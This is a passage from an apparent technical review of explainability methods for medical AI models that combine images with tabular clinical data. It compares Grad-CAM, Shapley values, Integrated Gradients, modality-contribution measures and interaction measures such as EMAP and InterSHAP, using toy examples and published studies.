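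The equations in *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* (Dash, Bewoor and colleagues, 2026) also let the image attend to a single clinical vector, but they don't add the image vector back afterwards. Since the attention weight on that single vector is 1, the fused vector contains only clinical information. A model built exactly to these equations would ignore the image, and its Grad-CAM++ maps would be blank. The published maps highlight tumours, so the actual code probably differs from the equations. Without the code, a reader can't tell how the image affects the decision that the maps are supposed to explain.

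### Complementary evidence and clinicians' trust

Showing the two together is still useful in practice because each can reveal a problem that the other can't. The heat map might be centred on a ruler in the image, for example, or the bar chart might have a long bar for a value that someone entered wrongly. Both methods are also easy to apply to an existing model.

Supporters also argue that the two pictures provide complementary evidence. In *SoleFusion-Net*, Sheikh, Balachandra and colleagues (2026) graded nerve damage in 504 people with diabetes from images of the pressure under their feet and a table of clinical data. They note that pressure can shift to the middle or outer edge of the foot before tests of sensation become abnormal, so a doctor might learn something from the image that isn't in the table.

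SHAP ranked a vibration test highest among the columns, as expected, since the researchers had used that test to define the grades. Sheikh and colleagues therefore asked whether the images added anything. The heat map and bar chart could not answer that, so the researchers compared models trained on different inputs. Accuracy was 71% with the image alone, 73% with the table alone and 83% with both, although their discussion gives 78.2% for the image alone. They also describe a borderline patient whose vibration test suggested severe damage, and say that the patient's normal pressure pattern helped the model choose "moderate". To confirm that explanation, they would have to change the pressure image and see whether the model's answer changed.

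Another argument for the pairing is that it earns clinicians' trust. Dash and colleagues report that most of the clinicians they surveyed found the explanations helpful and felt more confident in their diagnoses. The researchers attribute this to coherence between the two pictures, such as when the heat map marks a tumour and the longest bars belong to known risk factors. But they don't report how many clinicians answered, and their main results tables use words such as "high" and "very high" instead of numbers.

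Coherence is also weak evidence about the model. In the table of two toy models, the heat map and bar chart make medical sense for both models, even the one that barely uses the image. A doctor can judge whether the highlighted region and the column with the longest bar are plausible reasons for a diagnosis, but can't tell from them whether the model combined the two.

*Cross-Attention Multimodal Fusion for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with LIME, which alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Both methods highlighted the irregular edges of malignant masses, and the paper concludes that this validates the consistency of the model's decision-making. The overlap is evidence that the edges affected the output, but not that they affected it more than the clinical data did.

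Kiso and colleagues found that their heat maps were faint or scattered for healthy and mildly affected knees, and they suggest that doctors double-check cases with such maps. This works only if all the maps share a colour scale, because rescaling each map separately gives even a very weak one a bright spot. A faint map can also be correct for a healthy knee, because Grad-CAM removes evidence against the disease.

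### Replacing the bars with formulas

Another approach is to build the model so that people can read how it combines its inputs. MultiFIX limits each encoder's output to a few numbers, usually no more than three. After the whole network is trained, genetic programming searches for short formulas that imitate parts of it, varying a population of candidates over many generations and keeping those that match the network best. Separate sets of formulas then replace the table encoder and the fusion layers. The image encoder remains a neural network, and a Grad-CAM map helps explain each number it produces.

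A readable fusion formula can show that a model does not use one of its inputs. *MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 1,000 skin-lesion images, with a table of the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Balanced accuracy was 0.806 with the image alone and 0.812 with both inputs. The fusion formula showed that the prediction effectively depended on one image feature and not on the table. The table encoder had still learned features based mainly on age, so a bar chart of that encoder alone would have put age at the top.

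*Learning Multimodal Explainable AI Models from Medical Images and Tabular Data* (Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues, 2025) uses similar data with new labels to test whether the method can recover a known combination. The risk level was 2 for a melanoma and 0 otherwise, plus 1 if the patient was over 60. The network received only the final level, from 0 to 3, as its label. Genetic programming described the table feature as "age < 63", which is close to the true cutoff but reverses the direction. Replacing the table encoder and fusion layers with formulas lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.838 to 0.837.

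Readers can check such a formula themselves, and this one contains a mistake. The paper gives the fusion formula as 2*I* + *T* − 1, where *I* is 1 for a melanoma and *T* is 1 for a patient under 63. For an older patient without melanoma, this gives −1, which is not one of the risk levels. The paper's table of inputs and outputs fits 2*I* + 1 − *T* instead.

The method also works when neither input is informative alone. In *A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues, 2025), the correct answer in one artificial task was "yes" if the image contained a circle or one table value exceeded another, but not both. Models with only one input did little better than guessing. The best combined network reached a balanced accuracy of 0.940, and the version with formulas reached 0.975. A formula can do better than the network it approximates because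 it smooths out some of the network's errors.

The formulas became harder to read on a task that needed two features from each input. The image encoder mixed information about circles and triangles in each number instead of producing a separate number for each shape. Malafaia and colleagues had to plot the numbers for many images to work out what they meant. The fusion formula was still short enough to print, but they concede it was not easy to interpret.

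Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Automated and Interpretable Survival Analysis from Multimodal Data*, predicted survival in head and neck cancer from CT scans and clinical data, training on 1,653 patients and testing on 670 others. They combined the image and clinical features with Cox regression, a standard statistical model that gives each feature a hazard ratio, the factor by which the risk of death changes when the feature rises by one unit. The model used three image features and two clinical ones, and it ranked pairs of patients correctly about 84% of the time (C-index 0.838).

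This comes closer to putting the image and the table on a common scale, since every feature has a hazard ratio for the same outcome. An image feature had the largest harmful effect, and its heat maps consistently highlighted the tumour and its surroundings. But a hazard ratio measures the effect of a one-unit increase in a feature. That image feature varied only between 0.35 and 0.72, while the clinical features varied between 0 and 1, so comparing their hazard ratios can mislead unless the features are first put on the same scale.

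The image features remain hard to interpret. In a second version of the model, which used a lower-resolution scan of a larger area, the heat maps mostly highlighted muscle and other soft tissue. The clinical expert thought this could reflect muscle loss, which would be medically plausible, but found the maps too coarse for a definite conclusion. MultiFIX can therefore show how much an image feature changes the prediction without showing what that feature represents.

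## Putting image regions and table columns on one scale

An image region and a table column share a scale if one method divides a single difference in score among all the inputs. The method has to move the image and the table from their reference values together, instead of holding one fixed while it explains the other. In the worked classifier, a joint division adds up to the actual difference of 4 points, whereas the separate heat map and bar added up to 5.

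### Regions and columns as players in one game

The Shapley formula works unchanged for mixed inputs because a player can be any part of the input. A researcher divides the photograph into regions, treats each region and each table column as a player, and adds the players in many orders. To add a region, the researcher replaces its reference pixels, which may be blurred, with the original pixels from the patient's photograph.

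The toy patient's Shapley values from earlier (2.0 for the irregular border, 0.5 for the ruler and 1.5 for age) are a joint division of this kind. All three are amounts of score measured from the same all-zero patient, so we can say that age contributed three times as much as the ruler.

Integrated Gradients can also run through the whole model, with pixels and columns moving along the path together. At a fraction α along the path, all three toy features equal α. The gradient on age is then 1 + α, which averages 1.5 over the path. The border's gradient is 1.5 + α, which averages 2.0, and the ruler's is always 0.5. The resulting attributions match the Shapley values.

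The two methods can disagree because Integrated Gradients follows a path through values that no patient has. Suppose the model computed *L*² × *A* instead of *L* × *A*. Since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, every real patient would get the same score as before, and the Shapley values would not change. But Integrated Gradients would give two-thirds of the joint point to the border and one-third to age. The image's total would rise from 2.5 to 2.67, and age would fall from 1.5 to 1.33.

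Integrated Gradients evaluates the model on inputs partway between a baseline and the real input. This makes more sense for images, since a half-blurred photograph is still a photograph, than for columns such as sex or smoking status, which have no meaningful halfway value. The method also needs a model with gradients, which rules out decision trees. Shapley values work with any model, but they take far more computation when the image has many regions.

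### Three image methods on the same retinas

Xu and colleagues applied region Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM to the same 32 patients, whom they chose to cover different disease grades and several kinds of error. They examined eight of these patients in more depth, with these settings:

| | Region Shapley | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of the image | About 96 regions | Pixels | Cells of a feature map |
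| Reference | Blurred photograph | Blurred photograph | None |
| Negative values | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Adds up to the change in output | Always | Approximately | Not in general |
| Computation per photograph | About 3,000 runs of the model | 256 gradients per output | 1 gradient per output |

The regions were patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The 96 regions have too many possible combinations to try them all, so Xu and colleagues sampled 16 random orders and also used the reverse of each. Adding the regions one at a time in all 32 orders takes about 3,000 runs.

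Region Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the same total. For the patient whose log odds of macular oedema were 15.79 higher with the original photograph than with the blurred one, both sets of attributions should sum to 15.79. A researcher could therefore compare the sum of the Integrated Gradients values inside a region with that region's Shapley value. With Grad-CAM, the researcher could compare only the patterns.

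The region Shapley values were noisy. Xu and colleagues compared the maps that two independent halves of the sampled orders produced for the same photograph. The median rank correlation between them was only moderate, at 0.44 for the expected grade of retinopathy, 0.62 for macular oedema and 0.61 for whether the patient needed referral. Averaging both halves gives a steadier map than either alone, but the other 24 patients had only four orders each.

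Checking that the attributions add up to the full difference would not reveal this noise. Each order starts at the blurred photograph and ends at the original, so its steps add up to that difference even if the researcher samples only one order. Passing the check is more informative with Integrated Gradients, because that method can fail it.

The table's attributions were steadier than the heat maps. Xu and colleagues computed Shapley values for 16 columns on all 743 test photographs, once with each of two separate background groups of 64 patients. The two column rankings had a correlation of 0.89 for the expected grade and at least 0.95 for the other two outputs. The comparison with the heat maps is not quite fair, because the column rankings average over hundreds of photographs and each heat map describes only one.

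The image maps and the bars are still two separate explanations, because the maps are computed with the table fixed and the bars with the photograph fixed. A joint calculation would treat the 96 regions and 16 columns as 112 players, and the same sampling method could handle it.

### Image features as extra columns

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to run the image encoder once and add its output, a list of numbers called an embedding, to the table as extra columns. Sahin and Karacor (2026), in *Data-Efficient and Explainable Multimodal Survival Prediction in NSCLC*, did this for 377 people with lung cancer. A network already trained on other radiology images turned the CT slice with the largest tumour area into 2,048 numbers. The average over that slice and its neighbours gave another 2,048.

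The dataset was too small for so many columns, so Sahin and Karacor used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few weighted sums called components. They kept two components from each embedding and one from simple measurements of the tumour, such as its area and brightness. These five components and seven clinical columns were the 12 inputs to a model built from decision trees, which sorted patients into short, intermediate and long survival groups.

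SHAP is exact for tree models, so its 12 bars have none of the sampling noise of the retinal maps, and they are all in the same unit. On 75 test patients, the clinical columns had by far the largest total attribution. The embeddings contributed less, and the simple tumour measurements contributed very little.

However, exact bars aren't necessarily easy to interpret. One of the more influential image inputs, "pca_mean3_01", is a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers, none of which has a meaning a doctor would recognise. A heat map of this component would show only which pixels affect it.

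This matters most when the model is wrong. The model predicted long survival for one patient who survived only 104 days, and the bars show that image components and some clinical columns pushed it towards that prediction. A doctor can check whether the tumour stage in the table is correct, but has no similar way to check an image component that nobody can interpret.

*Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting mouth lesions that may become cancerous. The model uses two photographs of the same spot, one in white light and one showing the tissue's fluorescence, and 23 yes-or-no questions about symptoms and habits. The researchers ran SHAP jointly on the image features and the questions, then showed one total for each photograph and one for the questionnaire instead of showing each image feature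 separately. The totals are easy to read, but they don't show where in the photograph the evidence was.

In one example from You and colleagues, the white-light photograph counted against a lesion of this kind and the fluorescence photograph counted for it. The questionnaire had the smallest contribution of the three, but they describe it as the tie-breaker. That is plausible, but a Shapley value averages an input's effect over many orders of adding the inputs, which is not the same as the effect of removing that input from this patient's data. To confirm that the questionnaire decided the case, they would have to replace the answers with reference values and see whether the prediction changed.

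### Shifting a shared internal representation

In *Multimodal Explainability via Latent Shift applied to COVID-19 stratification*, Guarrasi, Tronchin and colleagues (2022) instead started by asking what would have to change for the model to give another answer. This kind of explanation is called a counterfactual. Their model uses a chest X-ray and 34 clinical columns to predict whether a COVID-19 patient will have a mild or severe illness. The data came from 820 patients in six Italian hospitals.

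One encoder compresses the table into 8 numbers and another compresses the X-ray into 4,608. A classifier makes the prediction from the joined list *h*. Two decoders, trained together with the classifier, turn the same numbers back into a table row and an X-ray.

To explain a prediction, the method computes the gradient of the classifier's output *C* with respect to *h*, then moves *h* in the direction that lowers the output for the predicted class:

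*h*^λ = *h* − λ ∂*C*/∂*h*

The method increases λ in steps of 10 until the predicted class flips. The decoders then produce a new table row and a new X-ray from the shifted numbers. The columns and pixels that differ most from their original reconstructions count as the most important.

Guarrasi and colleagues rescaled both inputs to run from 0 to 1, so a reader can compare a pixel's change with a column's. But the size of a change doesn't measure how much that pixel or column affects the classifier's score. A decoder could alter a column that the classifier barely uses, because that column usually varies with one that the classifier does use.

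For the whole table and the whole image, the method reports the average absolute shift per internal number:

Δ_table = (1/8) Σ |*h* − *h*^λ| over the table's 8 numbers

Δ_image = (1/4,608) Σ |*h* − *h*^λ| over the image's 4,608 numbers

The shift formula moves each internal number by λ times its gradient. Dividing one importance by the other cancels λ and leaves the ratio of the average gradients at the original *h*. The comparison between image and table therefore depends only on how sensitive the classifier is to small changes at that point, not on how far *h* had to move before the class flipped.

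The result also depends on whether the gradients are averaged or added up. Suppose the average absolute gradient is 1 for the table's 8 numbers and 0.01 for the image's roughly 4,600. The table would be 100 times as important as the image if we compared averages. But the totals are 8 for the table and 46 for the image, so the image would account for 85% of the combined total.

Importance measured by gradient size also depends on the scale of each encoder's outputs. If the table encoder's outputs were ten times larger and the classifier divided them by ten, every prediction would stay the same. But the gradients on those outputs would be a tenth as large, and so would the table's importance relative to the image's.

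Guarrasi and colleagues checked their measure by asking four radiologists to rate how important the X-ray and the table were for 96 patients. The method's correlation with each radiologist ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, similar to the range of 0.77 to 0.90 among the radiologists themselves. The researchers take this as support for the method, but like agreement with a doctor's outline, it is evidence of plausibility.

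### Modality contribution

A modality contribution is the share of a prediction, or of a model's behaviour, that a method assigns to the whole image or the whole table. The simplest way to calculate it is to add up the attributions within each modality. For the patient in the worked example, the Shapley values are 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the image and 1.5 for the table, or 62.5% and 37.5% of the total.

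Removing one feature at a time gives a slightly different answer. The score falls by 2.5 without the border, by 0.5 without the ruler and by 2.0 without age. These changes add up to 5, and the image accounts for 60% of that and the table for 40%. If we instead start from the all-zero patient, adding only the image features raises the score by 2 and adding only age raises it by 1, so the image's share is 67%.

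| Way of measuring | Image | Table | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to an empty input | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 1.5 | 62.5% |
| Remove from the full input | 3.0 | 2.0 | 60% |

The three rows differ because of the joint term *L* × *A*. Adding either modality to an empty input leaves out the joint point, Shapley values split it equally between the image and the table, and removal counts it in full for both. Without an interaction between the modalities, all three rows would give the same share.

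*Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (2025) applied removal to a model that classifies rare breast tumours. For each patient, it set the whole image or the whole table to zero, measured the change in the predicted probability of malignancy, and converted the two changes into shares. The shares averaged 63% for the ultrasound image and 37% for the clinical data. As in the toy example, any joint effect counts towards both shares.

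Contributions with opposite signs create another ambiguity. In an invented example similar to the tie-breaker, the model's average probability is 0.46, the fluorescence photograph adds 0.30, the white-light photograph subtracts 0.28 and the questionnaire adds 0.06, for a final probability of 0.54. The photographs nearly cancel each other out, so the questionnaire accounts for 75% of the net change of 0.08. If we ignore the signs, the contributions total 0.64 and the questionnaire accounts for 9% of that. Both percentages are correct, so a paper that gives one of them should make clear which one it reports.

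Rankings of modalities may be more reliable than percentages. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) compared three measures of contribution on two medical datasets. In each dataset, all three ranked the same modality first but gave different percentages. The measures explained separately trained models, so some of the disagreement may have come from the models rather than the measures.

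### The counting problem

A joint effect also makes the shares depend on how many pieces the researcher cuts the image into. Suppose a score rises by 1 only if nine image regions and one table column are all present. If each region and the column counts as a player, each is added last in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets 0.1. The nine regions together give the image 90%, and the table gets 10%. If the whole image counts as one player and the table as the other, each gets 50%.

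For an effect that needs *k* regions and one column, the image's share is *k*/(*k* + 1), so a finer grid moves the share towards 100% even though the model and the patient stay the same. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the score is a product of ten inputs that all go from 0 to 1, because each input gets a tenth of the credit. In Xu and colleagues' setting, the image's share of an effect that needed every region and every column would be 86% with 96 regions and 75% with 48.

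Effects that a region or column produces alone do not have this problem. Cutting a region in half divides its attribution between the halves, and the image's total stays the same if the halves' effects are additive. The classifier in the worked example also gives 62.5% with either two or three players, because its joint term involves only one image feature and one column.

One solution is to divide the score in two stages, first between the image and the table and then among the parts of each. The Owen value, which extends the Shapley value to players who belong to groups, does this. In the example with nine regions, the column would get 0.5 and each region about 0.056. The total for the image no longer depends on the grid.

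Researchers must also choose what counts as one modality. The model in You et al. takes two photographs and a questionnaire. If an effect needs all three, the photographs together get two-thirds of the credit when each is a separate player, but half when they form one group. Neither choice is right or wrong in general, but researchers should make the same choice for all the models whose shares they compare.

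### The same retinas, different shares

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, proposed a contribution measure that works with any model. It covers one part of one modality at a time and records the absolute change in each of the model's outputs. Let *D*_image be the sum of these changes over all image patches and outputs, averaged over the patients, and let *D*_table be the same sum over the columns. The image's contribution is

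*m*_image = *D*_image / (*D*_image + *D*_table)

Gapp and colleagues also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For the toy patient, the formula gives 60%, the same figure as removing one feature at a time. The formula uses absolute changes, so positive and negative effects in different patients do not cancel out, unlike in the knee study.

The measure was tested on two datasets that pair images with tables. The first has 16,266 photographs of the retina from 8,524 people, with seven columns that include age, sex and the number of years with diabetes. The task is to detect 13 eye conditions. The second has 444 patients with head and neck cancer, and the models use the tumour's outline in a CT scan and nine clinical columns to predict the time until a relapse.

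Gapp and colleagues trained two models for each dataset. One used a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, as its image encoder, and the other used a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them through attention. They covered 240 patches and seven columns for the retinal data, and eight large blocks and nine columns for the cancer data. They measured performance by AUC for the retinal data and by C-index for the cancer data, and guessing scores 0.5 on both.

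| Data | Image encoder | Image : table | Both inputs | Image only | Table only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | ResNet | 92 : 8 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
| Retina | Transformer | 67 : 33 | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Head and neck | ResNet | 65 : 35 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
| Head and neck | Transformer | 0 : 100 | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

The table's share on the retinal data was 8% in one model and 33% in the other, although both had the same photographs and columns. A modality's contribution therefore describes a particular trained model, and we can't conclude from it that a patient's clinical data account for a fixed share of a diagnosis.

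The method also gives each column and each patch a share of the total change, which puts them on one scale. Age was the most important column in both retinal models, accounting for 2.4% of that change in the ResNet model and 8.1% in the transformer model.

The transformer model for head and neck cancer did not use the image at all, which Gapp and colleagues call a unimodal collapse. In a similar model for chest X-rays with written reports, the image's share was only 2%. The cause is unclear. The cancer models use ReLUs, so a layer in the image branch may output 0 for every patient. Inspecting that layer's values would show whether it does.

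These shares are averaged over all the outputs, so they explain any one diagnosis poorly. In a chest X-ray that showed a support device, one patch had the largest effect on the score for "support devices" but the smallest average effect over all 14 classes, so it is blue in Gapp and colleagues' averaged map, the colour for the least important regions. To explain why the model reported a device, we would have to use only the changes in the "support devices" score.

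*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) also notes that Gapp and colleagues studied only patients with complete data, so their results don't cover the incomplete records common in hospitals.

### Contribution and accuracy

Gapp and colleagues define contribution as how much an input changes the output, whether or not the change improves the prediction. In the ResNet model for head and neck cancer, the table's share of the contribution was 35%, but the model did no better with the table than with the image alone. In the transformer model for retinas, the table had a similar share and raised the AUC by 0.074.

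The collapsed model shows the opposite mismatch, where an input that could be useful has no effect on a particular model. It gave the image no weight, although a transformer trained on the image alone reached a C-index of 0.678, better than the 0.605 of the model that had both inputs. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only 89 test patients.

Gapp and colleagues observed that modalities with larger contributions tend to perform better on their own, though they say this is not a formal validation. The pattern holds for six of their eight models. The exceptions are the collapsed model and a ResNet model for chest X-rays and reports. In the ResNet model, the image had a 59% share, although it reached an AUC of only 0.677 on its own, compared with 0.921 for the report. These exceptions don't necessarily count against the measure, because a model can depend on its less informative input.

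Some researchers instead measure a modality's contribution by how much the model's accuracy drops when they remove or alter that modality. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) argues that relying on accuracy has led to inconsistent findings between studies. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change, if the model gains as many correct answers as it loses.

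SHAP values and comparisons of separate models can agree. In Sahin and Karacor's lung cancer study, SHAP attributed most of the prediction to the clinical columns, and separate models reached a C-index of 0.631 with the clinical data, 0.553 with the image and 0.655 with both. The higher score with both supports the claim that the image adds useful information, which the SHAP values alone could not establish, but a gain of 0.024 on 75 test patients is weak support.

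### Does the patch size matter?

Gapp and colleagues state that larger patches do not substantially affect the estimated contribution. Their only condition is that patches must not be so small that covering one leaves the output almost unchanged. We can test this claim with small examples because the formula adds up the changes from separate patches.

Suppose the image has nine patches and the input table has one column. Removing that column lowers the score by 1 in every row below, but the image affects the score differently in each row. The last two columns below show the image's share when we cover the nine patches separately and when we cover them all at once.

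| How the image affects the score | Nine small patches | One large patch |
|---|---|---|
| Each patch adds 1/9 | 50% | 50% |
| The score rises by 1 only if all nine patches and the column are present | 90% | 50% |
| Any one of the nine patches is enough to add 1 | 0% | 50% |
| One patch adds 1, another subtracts 1 | 67% | 0% |

The claim is correct only for the first row, where the effects of the patches add up and have the same sign. As with occlusion, using small patches counts an effect nine times if the model needs all of them, and misses it if any one is enough. When two patches have opposite effects, covering them together hides both effects.

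The case in the third row could easily occur in a medical image. If an irregular border runs through several patches and the model needs to see only part of it, small patches would make the image look unimportant. Gapp and colleagues' condition about very small patches covers some of these cases, but how small is too small depends on the model and the image.

Their own choices also suggest that size matters. For the cancer data, they used blocks half as long as the scan in each direction, because they needed a mask that large to cover enough of the tumour. They write that choosing the size is "not straightforward" and call it a limitation of the method. They test different numbers of patches in an appendix, but say that a general guideline would need a more thorough study.

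The shares of 92% and 67% for the two retinal models are easier to compare with each other than with the cancer results, because both come from the same 240 patches. But a convolutional network and a transformer may respond differently to small covered squares, so part of the gap could come from the patch size. Repeating the measurement with several patch sizes, including one patch that covers the whole photograph, would show whether the gap remains.

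## When the image and the table matter only together

Any division of a score between an image and a table has to put their joint effect somewhere. We can also measure that effect by itself, with four runs of the model: with both inputs, with only the image, with only the table, and with neither. Reference values replace whatever is missing. If *v* is the score in each run, then

interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(image) − *v*(table) + *v*(neither)

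For the patient in the worked classifier, the interaction is 2 − 0 − (−1) + (−2) = 1, which is the coefficient of the joint term *L* × *A*. The image alone raises the score by 2, from −2 to 0, and the table alone raises it by 1, from −2 to −1. These two effects and the interaction add up to the full difference of 4, from −2 to 2.

The interaction is also the amount by which one input changes the effect of the other. Being over 60 adds 2 points with this patient's photograph and 1 point with the reference photograph, so the interaction is 1 point. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes a general version of this rule, in which the interaction of two features is the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present instead of always absent. A negative interaction means each input adds less when the other is present.

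As with Shapley values, the result depends on whether we use the score or the probability. Without its joint term, the toy model would have scores of 1, 0, −1 and −2 in the four runs, so the interaction would be 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, which give an interaction of 0.08. This interaction is 13% of the total rise of 0.61 and comes entirely from the curve that turns scores into probabilities.

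### Two inputs that do nothing alone

A hypothetical model outputs 1 if a patient has either an image finding or a 1 in a table column, but not both, and 0 otherwise. Half of patients have the finding, half have a 1 in the column, and the two are unrelated. An average over patients replaces a missing input.

Suppose a patient has the finding and a 0 in the column. The image alone leaves the output at its average of 0.5, because the column is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table alone also leaves it at 0.5. With both, the output is 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which accounts for the entire rise above the average.

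Shapley values give the image and the table 0.25 each, because whichever comes second adds 0.5. Shapley values always split a joint effect equally in this way, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes, so the two bars can look exactly like those of an additive model. One such model has the output 0.5 + 0.5 × finding − 0.5 × column:

| | Worked classifier | Disagreement model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
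| Neither | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Image only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Table only | −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, image | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value, table | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The difference matters if the column's value turns out to be a typing error. Correcting it from 0 to 1 would lower the output from 1 to 0 in the disagreement model, but only to 0.5 in the additive one. A doctor who saw only the two equal bars could not tell which change to expect.

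*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example with three independent features, each with an average of 0. The score is *X*₁ + 2*X*₂*X*₃, and all three features equal 1. Each gets a Shapley value of 1, although setting *X*₁ to 0 would lower the score by 1 and setting either of the others to 0 would lower it by 2. The paper proposes giving *X*₂ and *X*₃ a single joint attribution. In the worked classifier, the border and age would share an attribution of 3.5 and the ruler would get 0.5. This joint attribution is accurate, but it no longer separates the image from the table.

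Handling correlated columns better would not solve this problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* finds that Shapley values are conceptually limited for non-additive models even when the features are independent. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergy or redundancy, and describes extensions that report interactions as separate terms.

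### Taking the interaction out of a model

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) removed the interaction and checked whether the model got worse. Their method, EMAP, replaces a model's scores with those of its best additive approximation. They built it for images with text, but it works the same way for images with a table.

EMAP pairs each test patient's image with every test patient's table row and runs the model on each pair, which takes *N*² runs for *N* patients. Each patient's new score is the average score of their image over all rows, plus the average score of their row over all images, minus the average over all pairs. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model comes closer to the original over these pairs in squared error. EMAP removes the interaction with averages as the reference values, as the formula in *Foundations of Multisensory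 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. For the disagreement model, every patient's new score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the scores no longer distinguish between patients.

Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on tasks that need both inputs. On artificial data whose label depended on a product of the two inputs, EMAP lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. It lowered another model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, which its designers balanced so that neither the question nor the photograph would be enough alone.

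They then tested seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. Removing the interaction from the best model made almost no difference on six of them and lowered performance by 2.4 points on the seventh. On one of the sentiment tasks, a linear model reached 76.1%, a more flexible model 80.9%, and the flexible model's additive approximation 80.7%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from making better use of each input separately, though many researchers would have taken it as evidence that the flexible model combined the picture and the words.

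However, an interaction can be large without changing many answers. Suppose the eight kinds of patient in the worked classifier are equally common. EMAP then changes every score by only 0.25, and our patient's score goes from 2 to 1.75. Only the patient whose original score was 0, exactly on the boundary, could be classified differently. A test of accuracy would show almost no effect, although the joint term adds a full point to some patients' scores.

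Hessel and Lee make the same point by counting simple rules. With one yes-or-no feature from each modality, there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules, and an additive score with a cutoff can reproduce 14 of them. It can even reproduce "both are present" by adding the two features, coded as 0 or 1, and setting the cutoff at 1.5. The two exceptions are "they agree" and "they disagree". With three features from each modality, additive scores reproduced none of more than five million randomly sampled rules.

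The social media results therefore show that interactions rarely decided those models' answers, though the models may still have learned some. Hessel and Lee also caution that the results describe particular models rather than the tasks. A model with more training data or better encoders might learn interactions that these models did not.

### The interaction as a share of the output

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, introduced InterSHAP, which measures changes in the model's output and needs no correct labels. It treats each whole modality as one player. For every pair of modalities, it splits the interaction into two halves and subtracts one half from each modality's Shapley value, which leaves the modality's separate effect. In the worked classifier, the separate effects are 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 for the image and 1.5 − 0.5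 = 1 for the table. With two modalities, the result is

InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|image effect| + |table effect| + |interaction|)

This gives 25% for our patient and 100% for the disagreement model.

For a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average each term over the patients and then take the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel. In the disagreement model, the interaction is +0.5 for patients whose inputs disagree and −0.5 for the rest, so it averages to zero in a balanced group. This cancellation disappears if the researcher always explains the probability of the predicted class. Wenderoth and colleagues also define a local version, which takes absolute values for each patient first and then averages the shares.

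They tested InterSHAP on artificial datasets of 20,000 cases, training a network on each:

| What determined the label | InterSHAP |
|---|---|
| One modality | 0.2% |
| Only the two together | 98.0% |
| Either one, since both held the same information | 38.6% |
| Nothing (random labels) | 57.8% |

The first two results are what a correct measure should give. In the last, more than half of the network's behaviour counted as interaction even though it could not have learned anything useful from random labels, so a high share does not show that combining the inputs helps.

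On the purely joint datasets, the share that InterSHAP attributed to interactions between modalities fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. Part of the reason is that Wenderoth and colleagues made a label true only if exactly one modality contained a 1, so two modalities with a 1 were enough to show that the label was false. The networks also learned these tasks less well, and the researchers acknowledge that a fault in InterSHAP could have contributed.

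On medical data, the shares were much lower. In one dataset, the task was to identify the type of each of 7,132 blood-forming cells from gene activity and protein measurements. InterSHAP was 1.9% when the network joined the data at the input and 0.4% when it did so just before the output. These are averages, and cell types differed widely. The interaction accounted for 0.45 of a 0.52 rise in probability for B-cell progenitors, of which there were only 97, but almost none of the rise for the two common types.

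Another dataset, MIMIC-III, pairs hourly measurements from intensive-care patients with a short table of facts such as age. Depending on the model, the share was 1.2% or 6.8% for predicting a group of diagnoses and 11.0% or 12.3% for predicting death.

More recent training methods try to make models use interactions. *InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) hides random parts of each modality during training and requires the combined result to stay consistent. On MIMIC data, this raised InterSHAP only from 1.19% to 1.67%. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a rise from 1.34% to 2.54%, also on MIMIC data. Wen and colleagues' InterSHAP values stayed below 9% even for hateful memes, which often depend on the picture and the words together.

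Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, report higher shares for video with sound, which rose from 5–12% to 9–18%. But their default fusion step is a single linear layer, so each score is an exact sum of one part from each modality. If they measured models with this default, the interaction must have come from turning scores into probabilities, as in the toy model without its joint term. A share of a few percent is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which output it explains.

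### Four ways to combine slides and genes

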